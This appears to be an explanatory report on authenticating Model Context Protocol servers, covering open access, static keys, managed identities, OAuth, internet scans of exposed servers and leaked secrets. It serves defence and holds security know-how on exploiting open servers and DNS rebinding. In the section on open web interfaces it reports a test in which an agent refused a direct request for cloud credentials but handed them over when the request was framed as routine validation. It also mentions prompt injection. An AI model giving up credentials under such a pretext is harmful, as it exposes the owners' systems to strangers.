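# Authentication for Model Context Protocol servers: open access, API keys, managed identities and OAuth

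## How agents connect to tools and what authentication protects

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that gives AI applications a common way to use outside tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. Through MCP, an AI agent (a language model that can take actions as well as write text) can search a company's files, query a database or open a ticket in an issue tracker. Developers have adopted it quickly, and in July 2026 the project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

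A program that can reach a database or a mailbox needs a way to decide whose requests to carry out. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what that caller may do. Developers can set up an MCP server to accept anyone, require a fixed key, or accept an identity that a cloud platform verifies. They can also have each user sign in through OAuth, a standard that lets users authorize an application to act for them without giving it their password.

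### One tool call

The MCP host is the AI application that a person uses, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. It contains an MCP client, the connector that handles the protocol. The MCP server is a separate program that offers tools to the client. To run a tool, the server usually connects to a backend, which is a database, account or service.

*Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, illustrates the exchange with a weather service. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with each tool's unique name, plain-language description and parameter schema. In this example, the tool is `get_weather` and its parameter is a location. The host makes this information available to the model. When the user asks about the weather in New York, the model selects `get_weather` and fills in the location. The client sends this choice as a `tools/call` request,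 and the server runs the tool and returns a line of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies. The client passes the text to the model, which uses it to answer the user.

Nothing in these messages proves who sent them. Since the July 2026 revision, every request has carried the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and clients should also include their name and version, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. But any program can put any name in that field. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) explains that authentication and authorization happen in the transport, the channel that carries the messages. When a remote server follows the specification's authorization rules, the client sends an access token, a credential that is usually short-lived, in a header of every HTTP request.

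A server may use the token to limit the `tools/list` response to tools that the caller's permissions cover, so two users of one server can have different tools available. Model Context Protocol also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. This is a useful check on the action, but it doesn't identify the caller to the server.

### Local and remote servers

An MCP server can run on the user's own computer, where the host launches it as a subprocess. The two programs then exchange messages over standard input and standard output, the text channels an operating system gives every program. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, describes this transport, called stdio. The channel is private to the two processes, so a stranger on the internet cannot send the server a request directly. The user's account on the computer provides most of the protection that a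 login would provide elsewhere.

For this reason, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* advises against using its OAuth procedure with stdio. A local server should instead take its credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. These credentials are typically for the backend. For example, a local server for GitHub needs a GitHub token whether or not it checks who launched it.

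Servers were usually local at first. Early users downloaded them and ran them on their own machines, according to AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*. A remote server has a web address and exchanges messages over a transport called Streamable HTTP. It answers each request with either a single JSON object or a stream of events, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification requires clients to support both. One remote server can serve many clients belonging to different people, and strangers can also send it requests unless the network blocks them.

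A developer who moves a local server to the cloud therefore faces a new authentication problem. Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building and running agents, accepts only remote servers, and Microsoft's *Set up authentication for Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools* describes two places to host a formerly local server. The developer has to implement authentication on Azure Container Apps. Azure Functions requires a key from callers by default, but the developer can turn that requirement off in a configuration file.

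### The first hop and the second hop

The first hop connects the client to the MCP server, and the second connects the MCP server to the backend. Each hop has its own credential, and strong authentication on one does not secure the other.

Microsoft's SQL MCP Server, which lets agents work with tables in a Microsoft SQL database, is a good illustration. Microsoft's *Audit Frontier AI Agents with SQL MCP Server* (2026) sets out three ways for the server to reach the database:

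- With a username and password, the database logs record the account in the server's connection settings.
- With a managed identity, an identity that a cloud platform gives to a piece of software, the server obtains short-lived tokens without storing a secret. The password is gone, but the logs still name the application.
- With on-behalf-of authentication, the server exchanges the user's incoming token for one that the database accepts and connects as that user. The logs then name the user.

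When the MCP server connects to the database with a password or a managed identity, the database authenticates only the server. It does not verify the user, even if the user signed in to the agent with a very strong method.

The reverse is more dangerous, when a server is open on the first hop but holds a powerful credential on the second. In its guide to connecting Foundry agents to servers on Azure Functions, Microsoft explains how to switch off the default key but warns that this lets "any client or agent" reach the endpoint. It limits the option to private development and to tools that return read-only public information.

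If a developer overlooks that warning and the server's managed identity can write to a table of customer orders, anyone who finds the server's address can call the tool that changes an order. The server connects to the database under its own valid identity, so the database accepts the change and logs it under the server's identity. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, and the database's access controls work as the administrator set them. On-behalf-of authentication would stop this attack because an anonymous request has no user token to exchange.

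### Connection modes and whose identity they use

In March 2026, Microsoft's Foundry documentation listed five authentication methods for the first hop. Two use Microsoft Entra, the company's identity service, and differ in whether the token represents a particular agent or the Foundry project that contains it. The table also gives the shorter labels from Microsoft's 22 July post, *Building Agents that Act on Your Behalf with Toolboxes in Foundry* (2026).

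| Method | July 2026 label | What the MCP server receives | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-based | `custom-keys` | An API key, personal access token or similar secret | Shared |
| Entra, agent identity | `agentic-identity` | A token for the agent | Shared |
| Entra, project managed identity | `project-managed-identity` | A token for the project | Shared |
| OAuth identity passthrough | `oauth2` | A token for the user who signed in | Individual |
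| Unauthenticated | `none` | No credential | Anonymous |

The last column matters most for what a server can enforce. Under shared authentication, every user of an agent reaches the MCP server under the same identity, so the server cannot use that credential alone to give the finance director more access than an intern. Under individual authentication, each person uses their own account. The first time someone needs a particular tool, Foundry produces a consent link. The person signs in and approves the access, and later calls use their credentials. If they decline, the tool call fails.

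Microsoft advises developers who are unsure to start with Entra authentication where the server supports it, because the platform then handles the secrets and renews the tokens. This is sensible advice for storing credentials, but it makes a shared identity the default. A developer who needs the server to respect each employee's own permissions has to choose OAuth passthrough.

The list has barely changed since March, but the product around it has. Microsoft's *Introducing Toolboxes in Foundry* (22 April 2026) announced a preview of toolboxes, which put a set of tools behind one MCP endpoint. A developer now chooses the authentication method when connecting a tool to the toolbox, and Foundry obtains and refreshes the tokens. The agent connects only to the toolbox, so there is an extra connection in front of the original server, with its own credential.

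Microsoft's *Curate intent-based toolbox in Foundry (preview)* also mentions a connection type that isn't in the July list, `UserEntraToken`, which carries the end user's identity as OAuth passthrough does. The role users need for these sign-in flows is now called Foundry User instead of Azure AI User, but its permissions are the same.

A server may not support every authentication method its platform offers. For servers in Azure Functions, Microsoft recommends agent identity in production and the shared project identity only in development. But according to the same guide, Functions supports the project identity and not agent identity. A team that follows both statements can use only OAuth passthrough in production.

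### Three risks

Credential theft occurs when an outsider obtains a key or token and uses it. An access token normally works for anyone who holds it, and so does a static key, a secret that works until it expires or someone revokes it. The server usually cannot tell the thief from the owner. How much the thief gains depends on how long the credential lasts and what it gives access to. A credential can leak without a break-in. Microsoft points out that anyone with access to a Foundry project can obtain an API key stored in one of its connections.

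In a confused-deputy attack, an attacker who lacks some authority gets a program that has it to use it on the attacker's behalf, without having to steal the credential. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 account of a compiler that overwrote a billing file. Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers are natural targets because they hold credentials for backends and act on other people's requests. One defence is to check a token's audience, the service for which the authorization server issued it. MCP requires servers that use OAuth to reject tokens meant for any other service and forbids them to pass such tokens along.

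Over-broad access lets a legitimate caller do more than the task requires. An assistant that only needs to read invoices may hold a credential that can also delete them. The extra permission may do no harm for months, until the model makes a mistake or someone succeeds with a prompt injection, which is text planted in material the model reads to make it follow an outsider's instructions. Shared identities increase the risk. All the unpublished agents in a Foundry project use one agent identity, so permissions a developer grants for one are available to the rest. Microsoft tells administrators to treat that identity as having "a broader blast radius."

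Server-level authorization is often too coarse. Microsoft cautions that in App Service, its web hosting product, MCP server authorization controls access to the whole server, not to individual tools. A developer who wants one caller to read records and another to delete them has to add that check separately.

### How the specification's rules have changed

The first revision of the specification, dated 5 November 2024, had no authorization framework. It already had a transport for remote servers, so for more than four months developers could put MCP servers on the internet without a common rule for deciding who could use them. The revision of 26 March 2025 added a framework based on OAuth 2.1 and introduced Streamable HTTP (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

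The 18 June 2025 revision of the MCP specification classified MCP servers as OAuth resource servers. In OAuth, a resource server accepts tokens, while a separate role, the authorization server, signs the user in, asks for consent and issues the tokens. This separation lets a company use an existing login service instead of building one into every MCP server. The revision also began requiring clients to name the server they want a token for, to keep malicious servers from obtaining tokens that work elsewhere (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

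The 25 November 2025 revision of the protocol added support for OpenID Connect Discovery, a common way for login services to publish their addresses and capabilities, and let servers ask for further permissions as needed (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It also introduced client ID metadata documents, which are files that describe an application and whose web address serves as the application's identifier (Auth0, *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update*, 2026).

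The revision of 28 July 2026 made those documents the preferred way to identify a client and deprecated dynamic client registration, in which an unknown application registers itself automatically. It also tightened the checks a client makes on the authorization server's response and removed sessions from the protocol.

Deployed software lags behind these releases. In January 2026, Stack Overflow described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November one. The sample requests in Microsoft's toolbox documentation specify the March 2025 version, although toolboxes only appeared in April 2026. A particular server may therefore apply older rules than the current ones.

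A server may also apply none of them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) called authorization "OPTIONAL for MCP implementations" in the November 2025 revision, and the sentence remained in July 2026. A remote server that does support authorization "SHOULD" follow the OAuth rules, which in internet standards is a strong recommendation that a developer may depart from for good reason. A remote server that relies on a static key can therefore comply with the specification.

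An open server is harder to classify. The July 2026 rules on tools state that servers must "implement proper access controls". A server that lets strangers edit customer orders seems to fail that requirement, though a public weather service could plausibly meet it. Model Context Protocol plainly allows for some servers without authentication, because it includes separate advice for their developers. If such a server keeps a shopping basket between calls, for example, anyone who has the basket's identifier can use the basket, so the developer should make the identifier hard to guess and have it expire.

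## Servers that accept anyone

A server with no authentication on the first hop accepts requests from any program that can reach its address. Published estimates of the share of remote servers that are open range from 23% to 100% because the researchers searched different parts of the internet and tested for different things.

### From the handshake to the data

An anonymous caller follows the same steps as any other client. On servers that use a protocol revision from before July 2026, the caller starts the handshake by sending an `initialize` request that offers a protocol version. An open server replies with its own name, version and capabilities. The caller then sends `tools/list` and gets back the tool catalogue. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* demonstrates this with a command-line request that contains no credential.

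A server can list its tools for everyone and still reject a `tools/call` request from a caller it can't identify. Wiz, a cloud security company, found servers that did this. Others ran the tool, connected to the backend with a stored API token or database password, and returned the result. One returned the retirement-account balance of a named person. Another belonged to a business-intelligence platform and let anyone list the connected databases and query all of them. On a small number of hosts, Wiz also obtained temporary cloud credentials.

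Many open servers have tools that change data. Wiz found tools for creating, updating and deleting records in customer databases and identity systems. Wiz didn't call these tools because they could have caused damage, so it doesn't know how many would have worked.

An open server can cost its owner money even when the data behind it is harmless. In *Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?*, a report for the security company Bitsight, Cruz points out that strangers can use a paid API at the owner's expense or send so many calls that the provider blocks the owner's key.

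### Why the logs look normal

The backend receives only the MCP server's own valid credential, so its logs show little sign of this. Wiz notes that there are no failed logins or repeated refused requests to trigger an alert.

TrendAI's *MCP Security* warns that investigators also have trouble tracing an intruder's actions to a person. The MCP server's own log may record a network address, but without authentication it can't show who the user was.

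Wiz describes one case in which the logs can help. Some servers offer a language-model agent as a tool, and the caller writes instructions for that agent. If the owner logs the instructions, a request for passwords will stand out, but many owners don't have that logging switched on.

### How this differs from an open web interface

Developers left web interfaces open to the internet long before MCP existed. The developer of a typical REST interface chooses its addresses and parameters, so an attacker without documentation has to work out which requests it accepts. An MCP server provides that information in a form that a program can read. All MCP servers also use the same messages, so one client can explore any of them, whereas custom interfaces would each need custom code.

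If a server offers an agent as a tool and that agent can run commands on the server, the model's judgement may be the only access control. Wiz tested an agent that refused a direct request for cloud credentials but returned them when the request described the task as routine validation.

People are already scanning for MCP servers. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) examined 14 days of logs from a small web host that ran no MCP server. Correctly formed MCP handshakes came from 49 IP addresses, more addresses than for any other kind of probe in the data. Some of those addresses could belong to researchers, since a handshake doesn't reveal its sender's purpose. Still, the result suggests that an obscure address gives an open server little protection.

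### How many servers are open

The most detailed census dates from May 2026. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, for traces of the protocol, such as its header names. After excluding ordinary web pages, they had 28,715 candidates, each a distinct combination of IP address and port. They sent every candidate a handshake and kept the 7,973 that returned a valid MCP response. Two researchers then checked a random sample of 100 and found one false positive.

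Of the 7,973 live servers, 3,233 (40.55%) exposed their tools without authentication. Another 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29.00%) used a static token or API key. A few servers in the OAuth group were misclassified. Zhou and colleagues prepared 1,118 of the group for closer testing and removed 32 that required no authentication.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at a random selection of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the number of open servers should not be read as the number of data breaches. One server was connected to a company's customer database and let anyone query more than 5,000 records, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The company had meant the server for internal use and left out authentication by mistake. The paper gives no sample size, so these results can't support an estimate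 of how many open servers hold real data.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports that the company's continuous scan of the public internet had found 12,520 MCP services at 8,758 IP addresses by 28 April 2026, and over 21,000 servers by 6 May. Censys had started looking for them only on 24 April, so much of the increase probably came from the scan covering more of the internet.

Censys collected tool descriptions but never called a tool. It reasons that a server that properly enforced OAuth would not have let its scanner read those descriptions, so it treats every server it lists as accessible without authentication. Reading the descriptions doesn't establish that the tools work. About 90 servers advertised tools with names such as `run_command`, but Censys acknowledges that some of these tools could be dummies or could require a token when called. One server that appeared to expose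 a company's production settings and API keys was most likely a honeypot, a decoy meant to attract attackers.

Wiz did call tools, but not write tools. It found MCP in 80% of the cloud environments in its data, and about one in six of those environments exposed at least one server to the internet. Of the exposed servers, about 70% returned their full tool catalogue to an anonymous caller, about 42% returned real data when Wiz called a tool, and about 10% exposed a sensitive backend. A scan that only checks the catalogue can therefore greatly overstate how many servers return data, although leaving out write tools may account for some of the drop from 70% to 42%. Wiz doesn't publish the total number of servers, so its percentages can't be converted to counts.

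Earlier scans found far fewer servers. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* describes a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic that found 1,862. The team checked 119 by hand, and all of them listed their tools to anyone. But Knostic had used Shodan to find servers that answered handshakes without a credential, so its method favoured open servers. Bitsight's scan, which Cruz describes, found roughly 1,000 open servers. SiliconANGLE covered that scan on 11 December 2025 in *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear*.

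Several newer counts used other starting points:

- Bloomberry tracked servers on dedicated company subdomains, such as mcp.example.com, across two million companies.
- GuidePoint Security's *When MCP Deployment Security Makes You Say AI, AI, AI* covers servers that run on uvicorn, a Python web server.
- Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, combined eleven sources, including software registries, MCP directories and internet scanners.
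- Aleinikov (2026), in *MCP Server Security Best Practices (2026)*, used checks by AllMCPs, a directory of MCP servers.

| Scan | Date | What an anonymous caller could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 2025 | List tools | 119 of 119 servers checked |
| Cruz | December 2025 | List tools | About 1,000 servers |
| Bloomberry | March 2026 | Use the server without authentication | 38.7% |
| Censys | April 2026 | Complete the handshake | 12,520 services |
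| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | Reach the tools | 3,233 of 7,973 (40.55%) |
| GuidePoint Security | June 2026 | List tools | 2,045 servers |
| Padilla | July 2026 | Call a tool | 106 of 464 (22.8%) |
| Aleinikov | November 2026 | List tools | 4,664 of 8,774 (53%) |
| TrendAI | Undated | Connect without authentication or encryption | 492 servers |
| Wiz | Undated | List tools | About 70% of exposed servers |
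| Wiz | Undated | Get real data from a tool | About 42% of exposed servers |

The 53% figure appeared in December 2026 and is based on AllMCPs data from 30 November. Aleinikov's headline describes these servers as having "Zero Auth", but AllMCPs only checked whether they returned their tool lists to an unauthenticated request. Some may still reject unauthenticated tool calls, as some servers in Wiz's data did. Another 34% of the AllMCPs servers enforced OAuth and 6% used API keys, which leaves about 7% unexplained.

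The figures of 40.55% in May and 53% in November do not establish a trend, because a directory probably contains more intentionally public servers than an internet scan does. Directories list servers for people to find and use.

### What the scans miss and overcount

Most scans start with a handshake, which a well-protected server may reject. Padilla confirmed only servers that completed the handshake, so he excluded those that returned an authentication error. The 464 servers in his July run therefore leave out some of the best protected, and the open share of all servers may be lower than 22.8%. The census by Zhou and colleagues may have a milder version of this bias, because a server that rejected the handshake with a bare error page would have failed their check.

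Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the servers he tested in depth lacked OAuth. That figure can include servers that require an API key, so it may be higher than the share that accept anyone.

Duplicates inflate the counts. GuidePoint Security found 2,305 open servers, but 260 were named "news-extractor", 258 of them on one hosting company's network. GuidePoint removed all 260, which left 2,045. Censys lists 262 services with that name and did not remove them. Across the whole Censys dataset, 42.6% of services had exactly the same set of tools as at least one other.

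The totals also depend on what counts as one server. Zhou and colleagues counted each combination of IP address and port as one server. Censys also separated services by hostname and found 177 behind a single IP address. A company that hosts many servers behind one address could count once in the first census and dozens of times in the second.

Cruz's scan also missed servers at unusual paths, because it tested only three common ones, `/mcp`, `/sse` and the root of the site. A scan from outside cannot count servers on private networks either.

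Many servers also come and go. Padilla found that 193 of his 464 servers (41.6%) were missing three days later, which he attributes to short-lived deployments. That is probably part of the reason, but the scan itself also seems to have varied from run to run. In the three days before he counted those 464, the number of servers he confirmed had more than tripled from 140, while his list of candidates grew by only 13%.

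Since its July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol has distinguished legacy servers, which use the `initialize` handshake, from modern servers, which don't. Dual-era servers support both the old and new revisions. A probe that sends only `initialize` will now miss servers that are purely modern. Researchers can find those by sending `server/discover`, which every server on the new revision must support and which returns the server's versions, capabilities and identity.

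### The dispute over protocol versions

Censys and Wiz disagree about which version of the protocol open servers use. Censys found the March 2025 version on 89.4% of services and the original November 2024 version on 8.3%. Wiz reports that nearly all the exposed servers it found still negotiate the original version.

The handshake could explain the difference. Under Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025), a server must reply with the version the client offers if it supports that version. Otherwise, it replies with another version, preferably its latest. A server that supports both the November 2024 and March 2025 versions will therefore give different replies to two scanners that offer different ones. The version in the reply is one the server supports, but may not be the newest it supports.

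Neither Censys nor Wiz states which protocol version its probe offered. Censys may well have offered the March 2025 version, because it describes that version as current, although two newer revisions had come out by April 2026. Wiz's result is what a probe offering the original November 2024 version would produce. Scanners use both versions. Cruz prints a probe that offers November 2024, and Santander Pelaez recorded handshakes that offered March 2025.

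This explanation is an inference, and the two companies also examined different servers, Wiz in organizations' cloud environments and Censys across the public internet. But if both had measured the newest version each server supports, the two sets of servers would have to be almost opposites. A researcher could settle this by sending each server two handshakes with different versions, or by offering a version that doesn't exist and recording what the server proposes instead.

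Wiz attributes the open servers partly to old software, since the original version of MCP had no authentication framework. But if many of these servers also support later versions, their developers could have used OAuth and didn't. Updating the protocol version wouldn't close an open server by itself, because authorization is still optional.

### When open access is reasonable

Some servers have good reason to accept anyone. Cruz found a few that only let AI applications read the public documentation for a product or service, where requiring users to sign in would inconvenience them without protecting a secret. Wiz also acknowledges that many servers allow anonymous access by design, and says the danger depends on the backend and what the server can do with it.

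Tenable's *MCP Server Unauthenticated Access* (2025), which describes a check in a web scanner, classes open access to an MCP server as informational. The recommended response is for the administrator to confirm that the access is expected and doesn't expose sensitive information.

Public data justifies leaving a server open only if every tool on the server and the backend credential can reach only public data. A documentation server is safe to leave open if its credential can only read the published pages. If the credential can also read unpublished drafts, a flaw in one tool could expose them. Wiz therefore advises owners to restrict backend credentials to the minimum access needed and to require authentication for tool calls even if the catalogue stays public. An owner who pays for each request also needs to limit how many a stranger can make.

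Test servers need similar care. A demonstration server with no real data may still let callers run commands on its host machine. Censys suggests that the damage may be limited to that machine, which an attacker could add to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Other teams rely on a private network to keep strangers out. According to Censys, developers generally intend MCP servers to run locally or inside a trusted network. This can work for a low-value, read-only server on a small network. It fails when the server is less private than its owner believes, as with the customer database that Zhou and colleagues found. GuidePoint Security found the same problem with three open servers for Home Assistant, a home automation system, on residential connections in Spain, Poland and Romania. The servers had tools that could control lights, thermostats and door locks.

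Even on a network that really is private, Cruz warns that a malicious employee could use an open server, and so could an intruder who has taken over another computer on the network. Either would get the server's access to the backend without stealing its password. Network isolation reduces the number of possible attackers, but the server still gives everyone who can reach it the same access.

### Web pages that reach local servers

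A server that listens only on its owner's computer looks even safer, and developers often run one over HTTP while building or testing it. Cruz runs DBHub, an MCP server for databases, without authentication at a localhost address, which refers to the user's own machine. His demonstration uses a sample database of employees and salaries, but a developer could connect a real one in the same way.

Outsiders can't connect to a localhost address directly. However, the user's browser can, and an attack called DNS rebinding takes advantage of that. DNS is the system that translates a domain name into an IP address. The attack works as follows:

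1. The user opens a web page on a domain that the attacker controls, and the page loads a script.
2. The attacker changes the domain's DNS record so that the same name now points to the user's own computer.
3. The script sends a new request to that name, and the browser delivers it to the local MCP server.

Browsers normally prevent a page from reading responses from other sites. Here the domain name hasn't changed, so the browser treats the local server as part of the attacker's site and lets the script read the server's replies. The script can then list the server's tools, call them and send the results to the attacker. A firewall that blocks incoming connections doesn't help, because the request comes from the browser on the same computer.

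Aleinikov recommends that servers validate the Host header, the part of an HTTP request that contains the hostname the browser requested. In a rebinding attack, that name is the attacker's domain instead of `localhost`, so the server can reject the request. The check blocks the web page but does not identify the caller, so any other program on the computer can still connect using the correct name.

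Requiring a secret key in each request would also stop the attack, because the attacker's script doesn't have the key. A server that uses stdio avoids the problem, since it has no web address for a browser to contact.

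## API keys and other static tokens

The simplest way to close an open server is to require a secret key in every request. The owner gives the key to the people and programs that should have access, and the server rejects everyone else. Zhou and colleagues found this method on 29.00% of the live remote servers they counted. Both local and remote servers also use static keys on the second hop.

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of static key. An API key is typically a single string with no direct link to a person, while a personal access token belongs to a user's account and carries permissions from it.

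### Creating a key and giving it to a server

A developer who wants an AI assistant to work with her GitHub repositories can create a personal access token in her account settings, choose its permissions and expiry date, and copy it. The token is hard to steal until she puts it somewhere else.

Some users paste the token into the chat and rely on the model to pass it to the MCP server. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) warns that copies can end up in the conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a test in which the code editors Cursor and Windsurf saved conversations to log files that every user of the computer could read. It does not describe an actual theft through these logs. A malicious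 MCP server could also take the token from the conversation history.

It is more common to put the token in the host's configuration file. For a local server, the entry might include these lines:

```json
"env": {
  "GITHUB_TOKEN": "YOUR_TOKEN"
}
```

The host copies the token into an environment variable when it starts the server. The server reads the variable and sends the token to GitHub with each request.

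If the server is remote, the client sends the token to it in an HTTP header:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.example.com
Authorization: Bearer YOUR_TOKEN
```

The word "Bearer" means the server should accept the token from whoever presents it. Some servers expect another header, such as `X-API-Key`, and Microsoft lists a wrong header name or format as a common reason valid keys fail.

The Model Context Protocol specification forbids clients from putting access tokens in the query string, the part of a web address after the question mark. The rule is for OAuth tokens, but it makes sense for static keys too, because web servers and proxies often record full addresses in their logs.

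### Why local servers read keys from their environment

The specification's OAuth procedure depends on HTTP. When a client sends a request without a token, the server replies with a 401 status code and a header that helps the client find the login service. A stdio server has no status codes or headers, but the host launches the server itself, so it can supply a credential through environment variables.

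This keeps the key out of the server's source code, so the developer can publish the code without revealing the key. The model doesn't need to see the key, and the key doesn't have to appear in the command that starts the server, which other users of the computer can often read in the list of running programs.

All code in the server process, including third-party packages, can read a key stored in an environment variable. Any program the server launches normally inherits the variable, and other software running under the same user account can often read it too.

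The key is often stored in a plain-text file. Trail of Bits found that Claude Desktop's configuration file on macOS had permissions that let any user or process read it. Malware could look for the file in its usual location, and a backup program could copy it to the cloud. Following the specification's advice keeps the key out of the code, but the user still has to find a safe place to store it.

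### Keys in committed files

A developer who keeps the configuration file in her project folder may upload it to GitHub with the rest of her code. GitGuardian, which sells tools that detect leaked secrets, monitors public GitHub and in 2025 found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files, of which 2,117 (8.8%) still worked when it found them. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, the company partly blames official setup guides, many of which tell users to put keys directly in the file.

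Google API keys made up 19.2% of the working secrets and PostgreSQL connection strings 14%, according to GitGuardian. The connection strings are probably more dangerous because they can contain a database's address, username and password, which is all a stranger needs to log in if the database accepts connections from the internet.

GitGuardian doesn't report how many configuration files it scanned, so its count can't be turned into a rate. Three smaller studies did report how much they scanned:

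- GitGuardian's *A Look Into the Secrets of MCP* covers the code repositories behind servers on Smithery, an MCP registry and hosting service.
- DSE Experts' *We Scanned 463 Public MCP Configs* is a consultancy's study of configuration files.
- Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of servers in the official MCP registry.

| Study | Date | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
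| GitGuardian | Early 2025 | 3,829 server repositories | 202 leaked at least one secret |
| GitGuardian | 2025 | MCP configuration files on public GitHub | 24,008 secrets, 2,117 of them working |
| DSE Experts | August 2026 | 463 configuration files | 27 apparently real credentials |
| Kraishan | August 2026 | Code of 14,353 servers | 99 servers flagged for insecure handling of secrets |

The first result is about 5%, close to the 4.6% that GitGuardian reported for all public repositories. Kraishan's 99 servers are 0.69% of his total, but when he checked 42 of these findings by hand, only 16 were real problems, which lowers his estimate to 0.26%. DSE Experts' first scan reported 145 committed credentials, but most were also false positives, either placeholders such as "YOUR KEY GOES HERE" or references to a key stored elsewhere.

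Kraishan's low rate is compatible with GitGuardian's large count. He looked at code that developers had chosen to publish in a registry, and read at most 40 files per repository. Many of the configuration files on GitHub probably belong to people who use MCP servers and uploaded the files without thinking.

*MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol*, a 2025 analysis of cryptographic mistakes in MCP servers, found that some developers had published their own working keys for language-model services in their code. Anyone who finds such a key can run a model at the owner's expense, and heavy use could cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

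The losses can be much greater when the key gives access to a company's systems. In January 2026 the personal AI agent OpenClaw, formerly Moltbot, became the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. Within days, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in its users' public workspaces. One, a token for the note-taking service Notion, exposed all of a healthcare company's corporate documentation, and another gave full access to a financial technology startup's server cluster.

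Making a repository private protects the secrets in it less than developers tend to assume. GitGuardian found at least one hardcoded secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. In October 2025 a criminal group copied 570 GB of data from Red Hat's internal consulting repositories, including its clients' API keys and database credentials. The group claimed to have used them to enter clients' systems.

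### Malicious packages and other software on the machine

Users give keys to MCP servers that someone else usually wrote. Kraishan points out that a server installed from the registry runs with the user's credentials, network position and access to files. The host passes the key to the server at startup, so a malicious package gets it without breaking into anything. The package may also be able to read the configuration file and take the keys for every other server.

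It is unclear how many such packages exist. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-scanning service, used an AI model to review 17,845 MCP repositories, and the model marked 1,408 as likely designed to be malicious. VirusTotal checked only some of these by hand. DSE Experts and Kraishan found many false alarms in their own results, so the 1,408 repositories are better treated as suspected than confirmed cases.

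In the Shai-Hulud 2 attack of November 2025, attackers compromised packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, which many MCP servers also use. When someone installed one of the packages, it searched the machine for secrets. GitGuardian analysed the stolen data and counted 33,185 unique secrets from 6,943 machines. At least 3,760 of the secrets still worked. They were general development credentials, and the analysis has no separate count of those belonging to MCP servers.

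Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell profiles, editor settings and tool caches. A developer who deletes a key from her MCP configuration may leave several copies elsewhere. About 59% of the machines were automated build systems rather than personal computers, so a stolen key often belonged to a whole team.

### Keys sent to someone else's server

When a client sends a key to a remote server, the server's operator can read it, and so can the company hosting the server, if that is a different company. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a trade-off in MCP marketplaces. Users who run the server themselves keep control of their credentials, while those who choose a hosted server avoid the setup work but rely on the provider to run it.

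GitGuardian's *Breaking MCP Server Hosting* describes a flaw that the company's researchers found in June 2025 in how Smithery built the servers that developers submitted. A developer could set the build folder to a location outside the submitted code, and the build would copy private files from Smithery's machine. One file contained a token for fly.io, the cloud company that ran Smithery's servers.

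Smithery needed this token only to store server images, but it also gave control of the machines that ran them. The researchers could use it to access 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers, and run commands on those machines. They recorded incoming traffic on one server and saw a client's key for the Brave search service in the query string of a request.

GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the token the next day and finished the repair on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw.

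Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face's June 2024 disclosure that it had detected unauthorized access to secrets stored for Spaces, its application-hosting service. Hugging Face advised affected users to replace their credentials. The disclosure doesn't establish that the intruders took or used every secret.

GitGuardian recommends that servers receive keys from clients when needed and never store or log them. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* also calls passing credentials through the client the safest method in theory, if developers implement it correctly. At Smithery, an intruder who only watched the traffic would have seen the keys of clients that connected while the intruder was watching, whereas a server with a database of stored keys could have lost all of them at once. Neither design protects a key that a client sends to a compromised server.

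The key can also go to the wrong server. Kraishan found 370 registry entries, 4.2% of the servers with more than one published version, whose remote address had moved to a different host while the server's name stayed the same. He believes most were routine migrations, but a takeover would look the same in the registry. If a client follows the new address and keeps sending the old key, the new host receives it. Kraishan suggests that clients remember the original host and alert the user when it changes.

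### What a shared key hides

In Foundry, a team can store a key in a project connection, and the agent service sends it to the MCP server whenever someone uses the agent. Microsoft prefers this to supplying the key each time the agent runs. But everyone with access to the project can obtain the key and use it without the agent, so Microsoft tells developers to store only shared secrets there and to restrict who can join the project.

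If the developer from the earlier example stores her personal GitHub token in the connection, her colleagues can act as her on GitHub. Suppose a contractor on the project asks the agent to summarize a private repository that he isn't allowed to open. GitHub returns the files because the token belongs to the developer, who has access. It can't apply the contractor's permissions because nothing in the request identifies him.

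The same thing happens when the agent changes something. If the contractor asks it to delete a branch, GitHub's records show that the developer did it. If the key belonged to a service account, the records would name that account instead, which still wouldn't identify the contractor. The agent's logs may show who made the request, and an investigator could try to match them to GitHub's records by time. That won't work if someone copied the key and used it outside the agent.

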